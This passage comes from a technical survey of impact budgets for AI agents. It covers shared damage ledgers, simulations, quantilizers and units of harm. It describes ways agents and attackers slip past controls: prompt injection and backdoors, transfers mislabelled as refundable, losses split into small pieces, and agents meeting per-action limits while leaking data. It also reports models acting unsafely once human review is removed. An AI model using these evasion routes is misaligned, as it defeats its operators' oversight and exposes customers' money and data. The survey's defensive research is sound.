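| The jacket comes back and sells for $120 | $80 | $120 |
| The jacket never arrives | $200 | $0 |
| The payment service confirms that it never started the refund | $0 | $200 |
| The connection fails and nobody knows whether the refund went through | $200, until someone finds out | $0 |

Before an action starts, the control has to compare its charge with the remaining budget and reserve that amount in a single operation. Otherwise, agents that share a budget can use the same part of it twice, as happened in Khan's tests with a simple counter.

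The last row of the table needs the most care. *Agent libOS*, Zhang's design for software that runs agents, uses a similar procedure for computing resources such as tokens and processor time. After a timeout or crash, it charges the maximum unless it can confirm that the action never started or measure what the action used. It also never automatically repeats a call whose outcome is unknown, since that could send the same refund twice.

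In Mohammadi's design, trusted software outside the model calculates each charge from a description of the tool, so the agent cannot set its own charges. The software then checks the charge against the budgets for the agent, its workflow and the company, and refuses the action if any of the three is too small. In a speed test, reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 millionths of a second, but the test kept everything in one computer's memory. A production system would also need to save each reservation to disk and coordinate between machines.

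### What a budget guarantees

If every charge is at least as high as the largest loss the action could cause, the budget limits the actual loss in every run. But some useful actions have a very small chance of a very large loss, and charging for the largest possible loss would block them all. Several researchers therefore charge for risk, which changes what the budget can guarantee.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, takes this approach from insurance. The true charge c(a) is the risk of taking action a minus the risk of taking a safe default, or zero if the difference is negative. Risk here is a single number calculated from all possible losses, and the calculation can give large losses extra weight. The safe default is the least binding action with the same purpose. For example, an agent could save a draft instead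 of sending an email, or record a proposed table deletion instead of executing it. A contract fixes these defaults in advance, so the operator cannot choose a convenient one later.

The control usually cannot calculate c(a) exactly, so it uses an upper estimate ĉ(a). Starting with a budget B, it allows an action only if ĉ(a) fits into what remains, and then subtracts ĉ(a). Otherwise it blocks the action, takes the safe default or asks a person. Chen assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the estimates is too low. The guarantee is that, with the same probability,

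c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ B

for all the actions that the control allowed. The proof is short. The estimates cannot add up to more than B, because the control subtracts each of them and never lets the budget fall below zero. If no estimate is too low, the true charges cannot add up to more than the estimates.

The assumption is hard to meet because it has to hold for every estimate at once. If each estimate has a 95% chance of being high enough and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 estimates in a run are high enough is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. To reach 95% for the whole run, each estimate's chance of being too low would have to be about 0.13%. Chen also warns that standard ways of calibrating such estimates on past data can fail because the agent changes its behavior in response to the charges.

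The guarantee also covers only the risk calculated before each action, so an agent can stay within its budget and still lose more than the budget allows. For the same reason, Chen's rule never returns anything to the budget. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing $50,000, and the control charges the average loss of $500. If the control refunds the $500 whenever nothing goes wrong, the agent can repeat the action until something does. A refund is safe when the charge was the largest possible loss, or when the refund reflects a real recovery, such as the returned jacket.

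Chen does not argue that these charges improve outcomes overall. An agent steered away from one risky action may find a worse one that the control undercharges, or it may stop working because there is no safer way to do the task.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that sets how closely to check each tool call before it runs. It bases the charge for a call on average harm, which is the estimated probability that the call is wrong multiplied by the estimated severity of the consequences on a scale from 0 to 1. An optional ledger adds up these charges for all calls that run without a check. If the next call would push the total over the budget, CASEL has to check it first, for example by trying it in an isolated copy of the system or by asking a person.

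The ledger guarantees that the expected harm from unchecked calls stays within the budget, even if the errors are related, provided that every charge is at least as high as the true expected harm at that step. In the researchers' simulation, the charge was too low for 54% of unchecked calls. This is not surprising, because an estimate that is right on average will often be too low in individual cases. The harm from unchecked calls exceeded the smaller of two budgets by 10% and the larger by 2%. Checked calls caused about half of all harm in the simulation, and the ledger did not count that harm.

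The simulation compared several ways of choosing which actions to check. It had 20 rounds of 6,000 tasks, with 20 actions in each task. All versions except the agent without checks used the same amount of computation.

| How the control chose what to check | Tasks with a serious failure | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Most likely to be wrong | 14.8% | 6.9% |
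| Highest expected harm | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL without a budget | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a budget | 11.8% | 4.3% |

Adding a budget to CASEL made the results worse. Once the ledger was full, CASEL used its checks on whatever actions came late in the task, including those with little risk. It also sent only half as many actions to a person as it did without a budget, but for a given number of approvals the two versions did about equally well.

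This is evidence against using a budget to distribute checks, but it is less relevant to using one as a cap, because CASEL never stopped an agent that had used up its budget. It let the action go ahead after a check. The simulation also didn't include a language model, and the researchers relied on assumptions about how well each kind of check works. They plan tests on language-model benchmarks.

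### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and his co-author Laurent Bindschaedler also used a simulation to test a budget as an actual cap. In the simulation, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent can spend up to $50,000 per purchase and has a limit on how often it can buy. The company is willing to risk $250,000 in unrecoverable losses in one trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 time steps.

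On a quiet day, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase at each step, so the whole group proposes about 25. Then a supplier's prices jump, and every agent has a reason to buy at once. For 50 steps the chance rises to 5%, which adds about 125 proposals. A typical purchase is worth about $15,000. If the company cancels a purchase, it can recover 75% of the price on average, for an average loss of 25%. Because the recovery varies, the budget charges 52% of the price, enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases.

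With only the limits on each agent, losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs. They averaged about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance, although every purchase was within its limits. With a shared budget of $250,000, losses never exceeded the tolerance in 300 runs, so the true chance of exceeding it is at most 1.3% (with 95% confidence). Losses averaged 0.48 times the tolerance because the budget charged 52 cents per dollar, while the company lost 25 cents on average.

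The gap grows with the number of agents. The researchers kept the tolerance at $250,000 and changed the size of the group.

| Number of agents | Average loss with limits on each agent | Average loss with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

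The limits on each agent combined a rate limit with a maximum value per purchase, and nobody counted purchases across the whole group, so this is not a test of a pure count cap. A shared count cap could also have kept losses down, but it would have blocked more work. A $50,000 purchase has a charge of $26,000, so a count cap that allows for purchases of that size could permit only nine purchases a day, compared with about 25 on a quiet day.

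In another test, attackers divided a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. The limits on each agent let all of it through, and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 however small the pieces were, because the charge depends on the amount transferred, not the number of transfers. At 52 cents per dollar, that amount uses up about $239,000 of the budget. When the researchers also limited each agent to 5% of the shared budget, only $200,000 got through, even with 40 agents working together.

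The researchers also tested other group-wide controls. A circuit breaker stops all agents once observed losses reach the tolerance. Final losses were 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were reported instantly, but 2.2 times when reports were delayed by 50 steps. The breaker is triggered only by losses that have already occurred, while a budget can block a purchase before it is made.

A simpler cap counts the full price of every purchase, even when the company could get the money back. On a mix of refundable and final purchases, the damage-based budget allowed 1.8 times as much spending as this cap with the same safety, and 1.7 times as much as the best cap that applied one average charge to all purchases. The advantage fell to 1.2 times when the types of purchase were more alike, so separate charges are worth the effort mainly when actions differ a lot in how much the company can recover.

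The study also lists the option of giving each agent a fixed share of the budget, but reports no separate results for it. An equal share would be $5,000, and a typical $15,000 purchase has a charge of $7,800, so most agents could not make even one ordinary purchase. The shares of inactive agents would go unused.

### Work that the budget refuses

The shared budget allowed every routine purchase before the price jump but only 14% of those proposed during it. The refusals are a real drawback, because each refused purchase made sense for the agent that proposed it. Halving the budget still allowed 93% of routine purchases. Doubling the original budget to $500,000 allowed more purchases during the jump, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

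The more serious problem comes after the rush, when the agents have used up the budget and cannot make even ordinary purchases until the next day. An attacker could use up the budget on purpose to stop all other work. Separate budgets for parts of the company reduce the problem. When one workflow went out of control, the others completed 48% of their work under a single shared budget, but 89% when the faulty workflow could use only 60% of the budget.

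The company can also let a person approve extra purchases. With up to 50 approvals a day, 93% of purchases after the rush went through, which added $75,000 of risk. The researchers did not count this amount as exceeding the tolerance, because someone had knowingly accepted it. Whether that is reasonable depends on how carefully people review 50 requests.

These figures probably overstate how much work a budget blocks, because the simulation left out the last step of the procedure described above, which returns money to the budget after a cancellation.

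### When the charges are wrong

The budget limits losses only if the charges are accurate. In the main test they were accurate because the researchers calculated them from the same probabilities that produced the losses. The researchers then introduced several errors into the charges.

| Error | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| All charges are half of what they should be | 32% |
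| Attackers pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The company recovers only 25% during the rush, and the charges stay the same | 59% |
| The same, with charges corrected after 5 steps | 39% |

Charging too little is more dangerous than charging too much, because nobody notices an undercharge until the losses appear. When the researchers set charges at four times the correct level, the agents could carry out only 5% of the spending they proposed. An operator would see the overcharging right away and could fix it.

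The drop in recoveries is perhaps the most realistic of these errors, because a price jump that makes every agent buy may also make every purchase harder to cancel. The company then loses 75 cents per dollar on average but still charges the budget only 52. If the agents spent the whole budget during such a rush, losses would average 1.44 times the tolerance (0.75/0.52), even though the ledger total would be within the limit. Correcting the charges after 10 steps of the 50-step rush was no better than never correcting them, because the agents had already committed most of the money.

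Mohammadi also looked for evidence that agents act together in this way, using 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. Which outside action an agent took depended mostly on its task, not on the individual agent. When agents with different tasks in AgentDojo came across the same planted instruction, 84% of them on average took the same outside action, and at least 48% did so for each of the 35 instructions. Benchmarks use the same few models many times, so agents from different companies might behave less alike. But a single company is likely to run many copies of one model, and if it does, it cannot treat their errors as independent.

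### A budget against prompt injection

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* tests an impact budget, called TAS, on language models under attack. TAS gives each task 20 risk points. Before each step, it generates 200 possible outcomes and scores them with a set of rules and a smaller language model. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, with the most weight on the very worst, because an ordinary average would hide a rare disaster. TAS compares the result with the remaining points. If the step and several alternatives all exceed them, it ends the task.

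The main tests used Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, with four models including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. A direct injection puts the attacker's instructions in the request, and an indirect one puts them in something the agent reads. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behavior. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Attack | Attacks that succeeded without a defense | With TAS | With TAS but no budget |
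|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 76.9% | 45.2% | 85.5% |
| Indirect injection | 48.6% | 29.7% | 55.0% |
| Backdoor | 85.2% | 35.2% | Not tested |

TAS did not reduce ordinary performance. When there was no attack, the agents completed 63.6% of their tasks with TAS and 61.8% without it. On AgentDojo, TAS reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 56.7% to 63.3%. GPT-5.2 was already much harder to attack there, and the rate of successful attacks on it fell from 6.8% to 1.4%. An agent with TAS needs 2.34 times as much computing, mainly to generate the possible outcomes.

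Without the budget, the rate for every model was at least as high as with no defense at all, as the last column of the table shows. Removing the budget probably left the control unable to refuse anything. So although the budget seems to account for most of the protection, the comparison doesn't show that a running total works better than a limit on each action. Testing that would require a version of TAS with the same scores and a fixed limit per step.

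The results also measure how often attacks succeeded, not how much damage they did. An attack can succeed under TAS if its actions fit within the 20-point budget, and almost half of the direct injections did. A larger budget let agents finish more tasks but also let more attacks through. The researchers chose 20 points by comparing results at different budget sizes, so the number does not correspond to any loss that an operator has agreed to accept.

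The scores can also produce odd results. Under the rules alone, a harmless read takes 0.4 points, so 50 reads would use up the whole budget, much as they would under a count cap. Emailing someone outside the company takes at least 38.9 points, almost twice the budget. The language model's score can change these charges, but a shop whose agent emails customers all day would have to set the charges differently.

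## Choosing the unit of damage

A budget limits harm only as well as its unit measures harm. A good unit has to rank actions by harm and add up across actions. The control must be able to estimate an action's harm in that unit before the action runs, and the agent must not be able to lower the estimate by misdescribing the action.

Ranking is hard because harm depends on many factors, and no simple unit reflects them all. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, distinguishes six: how harmful the direct result is, how many people or systems it touches, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it.

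Whether an action is harmful can also depend on earlier actions. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. The email is harmful only because of what the agent read earlier. Suppose a fifth of an agent's emails contain private data, and the operator accepts a leak in 5% of runs. A control that cannot distinguish harmful from harmless emails can let through at most a quarter of them (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05), so it has to block at least 75% of the harmless ones. In a test designed to show this problem, a control that checked only the proposed email stopped every leak but also two thirds of the harmless runs. A control that traced private data from the read to the email also stopped every leak, but it stopped no harmless runs.

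Attackers in Mohammadi's simulation got past the budget by falsely describing final transfers as refundable. The charge against the budget should therefore depend on facts the control can check, such as the amount in a payment request, and not on the agent's description of its action.

### Money

The simplest unit is face value, the amount of money an action moves. The control can read it from the request, and the amounts add up exactly. But face value doesn't account for what the company can recover, so a cap based on it allowed less spending than the damage-based budget in the purchasing-agent simulation. It also can't measure the damage from actions that move no money, such as deleting a table.

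Expected loss covers deletions and takes recovery into account. It also adds up exactly, even when the losses are related, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Its weakness is that it ranks a 0.1% chance of losing the $200,000 customer table the same as a certain loss of $200, because both have an expected loss of $200.

A high quantile of the residual loss is more cautious. The 95% quantile is the smallest amount that covers the loss in at least 95% of cases. It worked in the purchasing simulation, where recoveries varied around an average, but it leaves out any disaster with a probability below 5%. The quantiles of separate losses also may not add up to the quantile of the total loss, as the last two rows of this table show.

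| Action | Expected loss | 95% quantile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain loss of $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| A 0.1% chance of losing $200,000 | $200 | $0 | $4,000 |
| A 4% chance of losing $1,000 | $40 | $0 | $800 |
| Two independent actions with a 4% chance of losing $1,000 each | $80 | $1,000 | $1,032 |

A budget that charged the 95% quantile would charge nothing for either of the two actions in the last row. Together, though, they have a 7.8% chance of losing at least $1,000, so their joint quantile is $1,000. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which is close to what TAS uses, avoids both problems. It charges the rare disaster 20 times as much as the certain loss of $200. The separate charges for the two smaller risks add up to $1,600, more than their joint figure of $1,032, and under this measure separate charges never add up to less than the joint figure.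 The drawback is that someone has to estimate the worst outcomes, and these usually have the least data.

### Repairs, records and events

An operator who cannot put a price on a loss may still know the cost or time needed to restore the system. This measure distinguishes between the two databases in the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, where the same kind of deletion was temporary on Cassandra and often permanent on MySQL. The control can estimate it in advance if someone has tested the backups. Hours of repair work can be added across systems, but downtime can't, because two systems can be down at once. Nobody can restore the secrecy of leaked data, so this unit either leaves out leaks or gives them an infinite value.

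The cost of repair also depends on what counts as restored. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that installs a malicious update, which adds its computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The agent could disconnect the computer and stop the malicious program or, at much greater cost, wipe the disk, reinstall everything, change all passwords and check the rest of the network. The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans, which people rated on eight qualities, including thoroughness, speed and the avoidance of new harm. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. But when two people judged the same 130 pairs, they agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An operator who charges for the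 cost of repair therefore has to specify the repair first.

Counting the records or people affected requires less judgment. A database can often report how many rows a command would change before committing the change, and the total is the same whether the agent changes those rows with one command or a thousand. However, a thousand lines of an old log count as much as a thousand medical records. Adding up the counts from each action also counts a customer twice if two actions affect them, so the control has to keep a list of those affected, not just a total.

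The crudest option is to count only harmful events. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, normally records a 1 for each step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area, and a 0 otherwise. These values can be summed, and harmless reads don't use up the budget as they do under a cap on the number of actions. But a scratch counts as much as a collision, and for a tool-using agent someone has to recognize the harmful event before it happens.

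### Attainable utility and the paperclip

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) needs neither prices nor a list of harms. Its charges, which are changes in the agent's ability to achieve various goals, add up in a useful way. If an agent divides an action into two steps, its ability to achieve a goal moves from Q₀ to Q₁ and then to Q₂, and

|Q₂ − Q₀| ≤ |Q₁ − Q₀| + |Q₂ − Q₁|.

Splitting an action into two steps can raise the total charge but never lower it, as long as the agent compares both steps over the same future period.

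The resulting number has no obvious meaning, so it is hard to tell whether an impact of 0.3 is a lot. Turner's early version of AUP handles this with a reference action, as in the paint example. The designer builds a device that makes one paperclip when it receives a signal, and the agent calculates the impact of sending that signal. Turner calls this impact the ImpactUnit, and the agent's budget is N units. If making a paperclip has an impact of 0.002 and N is 50, the agent can cause a total impact of at most 0.1.

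An agent could enlarge its budget by making paperclips more disruptive. Turner therefore gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. This penalty outweighs the highest possible task utility, which is 1. The agent also recalculates the unit at every step and uses the smallest positive value it has found so far. The designer can calculate the impact of 50 similar actions and take the smallest, in case the reference action has an unexpectedly large impact.

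These safeguards make the budget conservative, but they can also make the agent useless. One unusually low estimate permanently reduces the budget. If the estimates are 0.002, 0.0001 and 0.002, the budget of 50 units falls from 0.1 to 0.005 and stays there. If the unit is estimated to be zero, the agent may do nothing. A budget that suits one situation may be far too small in another where every useful action has a larger effect.

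Choosing a paperclip as the unit also leaves open how large N should be. As with the penalty weight, Turner suggests starting cautiously and gradually loosening the limit, but he acknowledges the objection that people may get greedy and keep raising N.

The shop could use a routine email as its reference action and allow the agent the impact of 1,000 emails. To count the deletion of the customer table against that limit, the control would still have to work out how many emails would have the same impact. The ranking of actions depends entirely on the underlying measure of impact, because the reference action only sets the scale.

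| Unit | Ranks actions by harm? | Adds up? | Can the control estimate it in advance? | Can the agent misstate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | Only for money that is gone for good | Yes | Yes, from the request | Hardly |
| Expected loss | Treats rare disasters like small certain losses | Yes | Needs probabilities | Yes, if the control relies on the agent's description |
| 95% quantile of residual loss | Ignores rarer disasters | Not always | Needs data on large losses | Yes, in the same way |
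| Average of the worst 5% | Yes, if the losses have a price | Yes, or slightly too high | Needs data on the rarest losses | Yes, in the same way |
| Cost or time to restore | Not for leaks | Cost does, time doesn't | Yes, with tested backups | Only if nobody checks the backups |
| Records or people affected | Ignores how sensitive they are | Only without double counting | Often | Hardly |
| Change in attainable utility | Ignores whether the change is good | Yes, or too high | Needs a model of the world | Yes, because it uses the agent's predictions |
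| Harmful events | Treats all events alike | Yes | Only with a reliable detector | Depends on the detector |

For the shop, the average of the worst 5% is the best unit for payments, and a count of records is more practical for customer data.

### Separate budgets for different harms

The shop could combine the two units by pricing each in dollars. For example, it could count each disclosed customer record as $10 and each minute of downtime as $20, and give the agent a single budget of $1,000. An agent that spends no money and causes no downtime could then disclose 100 records. If the owner would never accept that, a single budget is the wrong design, even if the prices are carefully calculated.

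With separate budgets of $1,000, 20 records and 15 minutes, the agent cannot disclose more records by saving money. An action that causes several kinds of harm draws on each of the corresponding budgets, and the control refuses it if any of them has too little left. However, the worst cases add up. At the same prices, the agent could use up all three budgets and cause $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500 of harm. It might also have to stop work after using up its 15 minutes, even if it has spent hardly any money.

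Whether two harms should share a budget depends on whether there is an accepted exchange rate between them. If the shop's contracts require it to pay business customers $20 for every minute of downtime, and nobody else suffers from the outage, downtime can be counted in dollars. No market or contract determines how much money makes up for exposing a person's medical history, so any rate would be a value judgment, and the people harmed may disagree with the company that sets it. A single budget applies that judgment automatically every time the agent acts. Separate budgets also require judgments about how much of each harm is acceptable, but the owner makes them openly and in advance.

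Leaving a harm out of the budget is worse than giving it an uncertain dollar value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models an agent whose objective covers only some of the things its owner cares about, such as money and privacy. When resources are limited, the agent can improve what its objective measures by sacrificing the rest. The paper states the conditions under which endlessly optimizing any such incomplete objective makes the owner's overall situation arbitrarily bad. The model deals with objectives rather than caps, but an agent trying to conserve a dollar budget for damage could similarly shift harm to whatever the budget leaves out.

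Yu and colleagues avoid exchange rates in a different way. Their control keeps a ledger of five kinds of harm: leaks of private data, financial actions, irreversible actions, messages to others and security events. A run counts as harmful if any of the five occurs, so a single unwanted message counts the same as an emptied bank account.

### Whether benefits can offset harm

An agent that makes the shop $200,000 in extra sales and then deletes the customer table has caused no net loss. If benefits could refill the damage budget, the control would allow that deletion. The agent would also have a reason to exaggerate its benefits.

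*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows why harm and benefit need separate accounts even for a single action. In its example, half of patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, since treatment 1 cures 60% and half of the remaining 40% survive anyway.

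| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Benefit: patients who survive only because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Harm: patients who die only because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Benefit minus harm | 30% | 30% |

The 10% are patients whom treatment 2 kills but who would have survived without treatment. They make up 20% of the 50% who would have survived untreated. Doctors prefer treatment 1, but an agent that looks only at outcomes has no reason to prefer it.

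Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the average of

max(0, U(default) − U(action)),

where U(default) is how well off the person would have been if the agent had taken a default action, and U(action) is how well off the person actually is. The benefit is the same with the two terms reversed. They prove that the expected benefit minus the expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make it more careful, they subtract λ times the harm from its utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

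The measured damage depends on whether outcomes are averaged before or after they are compared. Chen's budget compares the overall risk of the action with that of the default. If risk means the probability of death, treatment 2 has a charge of zero, because it lowers that probability from 50% to 20%. Richens and colleagues compare the two outcomes case by case before averaging, so the patients the treatment saves do not offset those it kills.

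This version is closer to what people mean by harm, but it is harder to estimate because it requires knowing what would have happened to the same person otherwise. We can't learn that from outcome statistics. Based on the survival rates alone, the harm of either treatment could be anything from 0 to 20%. Richens and colleagues describe how to calculate upper bounds on harm, and a cautious control could count each action at its upper bound, but here it would count both treatments at 20%. The comparison is easier for most tool calls. If the agent doesn't send a refund, for example, no refund is sent.

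A charge against the budget should therefore be reduced only when the same loss is recovered, as with the returned jacket. Profit from another sale does not repair the damage, though it is a reason to employ the agent.

### A total, a rate or an event per run

With the same unit of damage, the shop could cap the total harm in a run, the average harm per action, or the share of runs in which any harm occurs.

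A harm rate per action is the easiest to misread. Suppose the shop's agent takes 40 actions in every run, and in 20 of 100 runs the last action leaks a customer's data. The harm rate in each of those 20 runs is only 2.5%, so every run meets a limit of 5% per action, even though a fifth of all runs end in a leak.

Yu and colleagues prove this in general. For any limit α on the rate of harmful actions and any higher probability p, an agent can keep the rate in every run at or below α and still cause harm with probability p per run. This happens when each run has at least 1/α actions and only the last can be harmful. Harmless actions lower the rate, so an agent could even meet the limit by reading more records. They don't lower a total.

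The researchers then tested the difference on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions. They recorded 984 runs with each of two open models and replayed them with a control that scores each proposed action and stops the agent before the first one above a threshold. In one version they chose the threshold to limit the harm rate per action. In the other they limited the share of runs with harm, using half the runs to set the threshold and the other half to test it. They picked the highest threshold for which

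(1 + number of harmful runs) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of runs used. With n = 492 and a limit of 5%, at most 23 of those runs may contain harm before the agent stops.

| Model and limit | Harm per action, with a limit per action | Runs with harm, with a limit per action | Runs with harm, with a limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 7.7% |
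| Qwen3-14B, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 8.5% |

Without any control, harm occurred in 13.3% of runs with the first model and 22.5% with the second. So in three of the four cases, the per-action limit prevented no measurable harm, although the agents stayed well within it.

The limit per run worked, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its tasks without a control, 26.1% with a limit of 10% and 16.8% with a limit of 5%. Qwen3 completed almost none at 5%. These figures and the last column of the table come from a version that scored each action together with a random selection of earlier records. Tracing the private data gave similar results on AgentDojo, so the advantage tracing showed in the purpose-built tests may not carry over to ordinary work.

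The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the limit, because the version with a per-action limit also saw only the current action. Nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors, and it can miss a leak if the agent rewords the data. The guarantee holds only on average and assumes future runs resemble the recorded ones.

Safety tests also commonly give each run a yes-or-no verdict. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) has a judge mark each possible run as safe or unsafe and scores the agent by how likely its runs are to be safe. Such a verdict suits harms that are unacceptable even once. It cannot limit the size of a harm, because once a run has leaked one record, leaking a thousand more doesn't change the verdict. When losses vary in size, it is better to limit their total.

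### Quantilizers: a limit without a unit

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed to limit harm without measuring it. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those human employees usually take. It ranks these actions by how useful they seem and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 10% when q = 0.1. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes expected utility.

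The guarantee takes two steps. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops the less useful actions and divides the probabilities of the rest by q so that they add up to 1 again. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm from action a, which nobody has to know but which must not be negative, and let C be the average harm in the base distribution. Then

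Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a) = C/q.

Suppose the shop's employees answer complaints in 100 equally common ways, and one of those ways does $200 of damage that nobody has noticed. The average harm, C, is $2. If the harmful answer looks like one of the ten most useful, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it a tenth of the time, so its average harm is $20, which is exactly C/q. An agent that always picks the answer that looks best might choose the harmful one every time and do $200 of damage per complaint.

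The bound holds for every kind of harm at once. If employees rarely leak data or cause outages, the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as they are to do either, and no one has to decide how many leaks are as bad as one outage. Adding a bonus for imitating people to the agent's objective doesn't provide this bound. According to the blog post *when to use quantilization*, such an agent tends to settle on a single best action, which may do unlimited hidden harm.

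The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If employees cause a disaster once in 10,000 complaints, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one as often as once in 100. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, proves that the tendencies that lead optimizing agents to seek power also arise in quantilizers whose base distribution makes all options equally likely. A quantilizer's safety comes from imitating people who behave well, not from random choice alone.

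MIRI notes that repeated decisions are another problem. Suppose harm occurs only if the agent takes two particular actions in a row, and employees take each one independently 1% of the time. Employees then take both in 0.01% of cases. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that decides each step separately may take each action 10% of the time and both 1% of the time, which makes the combination 100 times as frequent instead of 10. Over 40 steps, the factor could reach 10⁴⁰. Choosing among whole plans restores the factor of 10, but requires a base distribution of whole plans.

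*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) adds that the bound is useful when the agent's measure of usefulness overestimates how good some actions are. If the measure can instead underestimate them by any amount, plain imitation or optimization gives a better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so an ordinary learning agent leaned forward and fell over. In another, a pinball agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Quantilizers did better than the optimizing agents in all three. But they clearly outperformed plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

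### How well people and models judge severity

Every approach here except quantilizers needs a person or system to judge how bad an action would be. Shang and colleagues tested how language models respond when the potential harm changes. They started from 157 recorded runs and created 1,249 scenarios, most by changing one feature and keeping the rest as similar as possible. In one, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight while a video editor is running, and the variation replaces the editor with an intensive-care monitor. Each of 20 models then chose the next action.

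When a safe way to fulfill the request existed, leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases. When there was none, and the agent should have refused, asked or suggested something else, they acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases. Most open models acted unsafely in 58% to 83% of these latter cases.

Removing the chance for a person to review the action had the largest effect. Models acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases where they had acted safely in the original scenario. Increasing the number of people or systems affected led to unsafe actions in only 14 of 78 such cases. In one example, models initially withheld customers' personal data from an outsider, but sent it once the user had approved sharing in advance and was no longer available. The data was the same, so the harm from sending it was too. An operator should therefore not infer the size of a charge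 from how cautiously the agent behaves.

Recognizing a risk also didn't ensure a safe action. Even when the small model Llama-3.1-8B described a risk and its consequences in its reasoning, about half of its actions were unsafe.

Judging someone else's action is easier. Three people who each labeled 84 actions as safe or unsafe agreed 89% of the time. The majority vote of five model judges matched the human label in 79% of cases, and in 97% of the cases where all five agreed. Finer distinctions seem harder. People agreed only 64% of the time on a four-level scale of how well a model had recognized the risk, and Waghmare or Sufi changed about half of the draft labels they reviewed on a five-class scale of reversibility.

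None of these tests required a model to estimate the amount of damage, so they do not show how accurately a model could set a charge in dollars. They do support using a few broad classes with a fixed charge for each. If model judges disagree about the class, the control can charge for the worst one any of them named.

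## Splitting harm into many small actions

A control that correctly estimates the harm from each action can still allow a large loss if the loss is spread over many small actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this a decomposition attack when someone deliberately divides a harmful goal into pieces that would each pass a filter. It can also happen without an attacker. An agent that misreads the refund policy and wrongly pays 100 customers $50 each costs the shop $5,000.

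In a banking example from *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026), one transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest structuring, a kind of fraud that keeps each payment too small to attract attention. Marín and Chaudhary point out that the authorization system in Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, evaluates each request with no memory of earlier ones. They propose searching an agent's history for suspicious patterns, but have not yet measured how well this works. A budget adds up the $24,000 whatever the order or destination of the transfers, so it doesn't require detecting a pattern.

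### A $5,000 theft in parts

Suppose someone tricks the shop's agent into trying to pay out $5,000 in refunds. The table shows how much the thief gets if the shop uses only one of its three limits and the agent has done nothing else that day.

| How the thief divides the $5,000 | Per-action limit of $100 | Count cap of 40 | Impact budget of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
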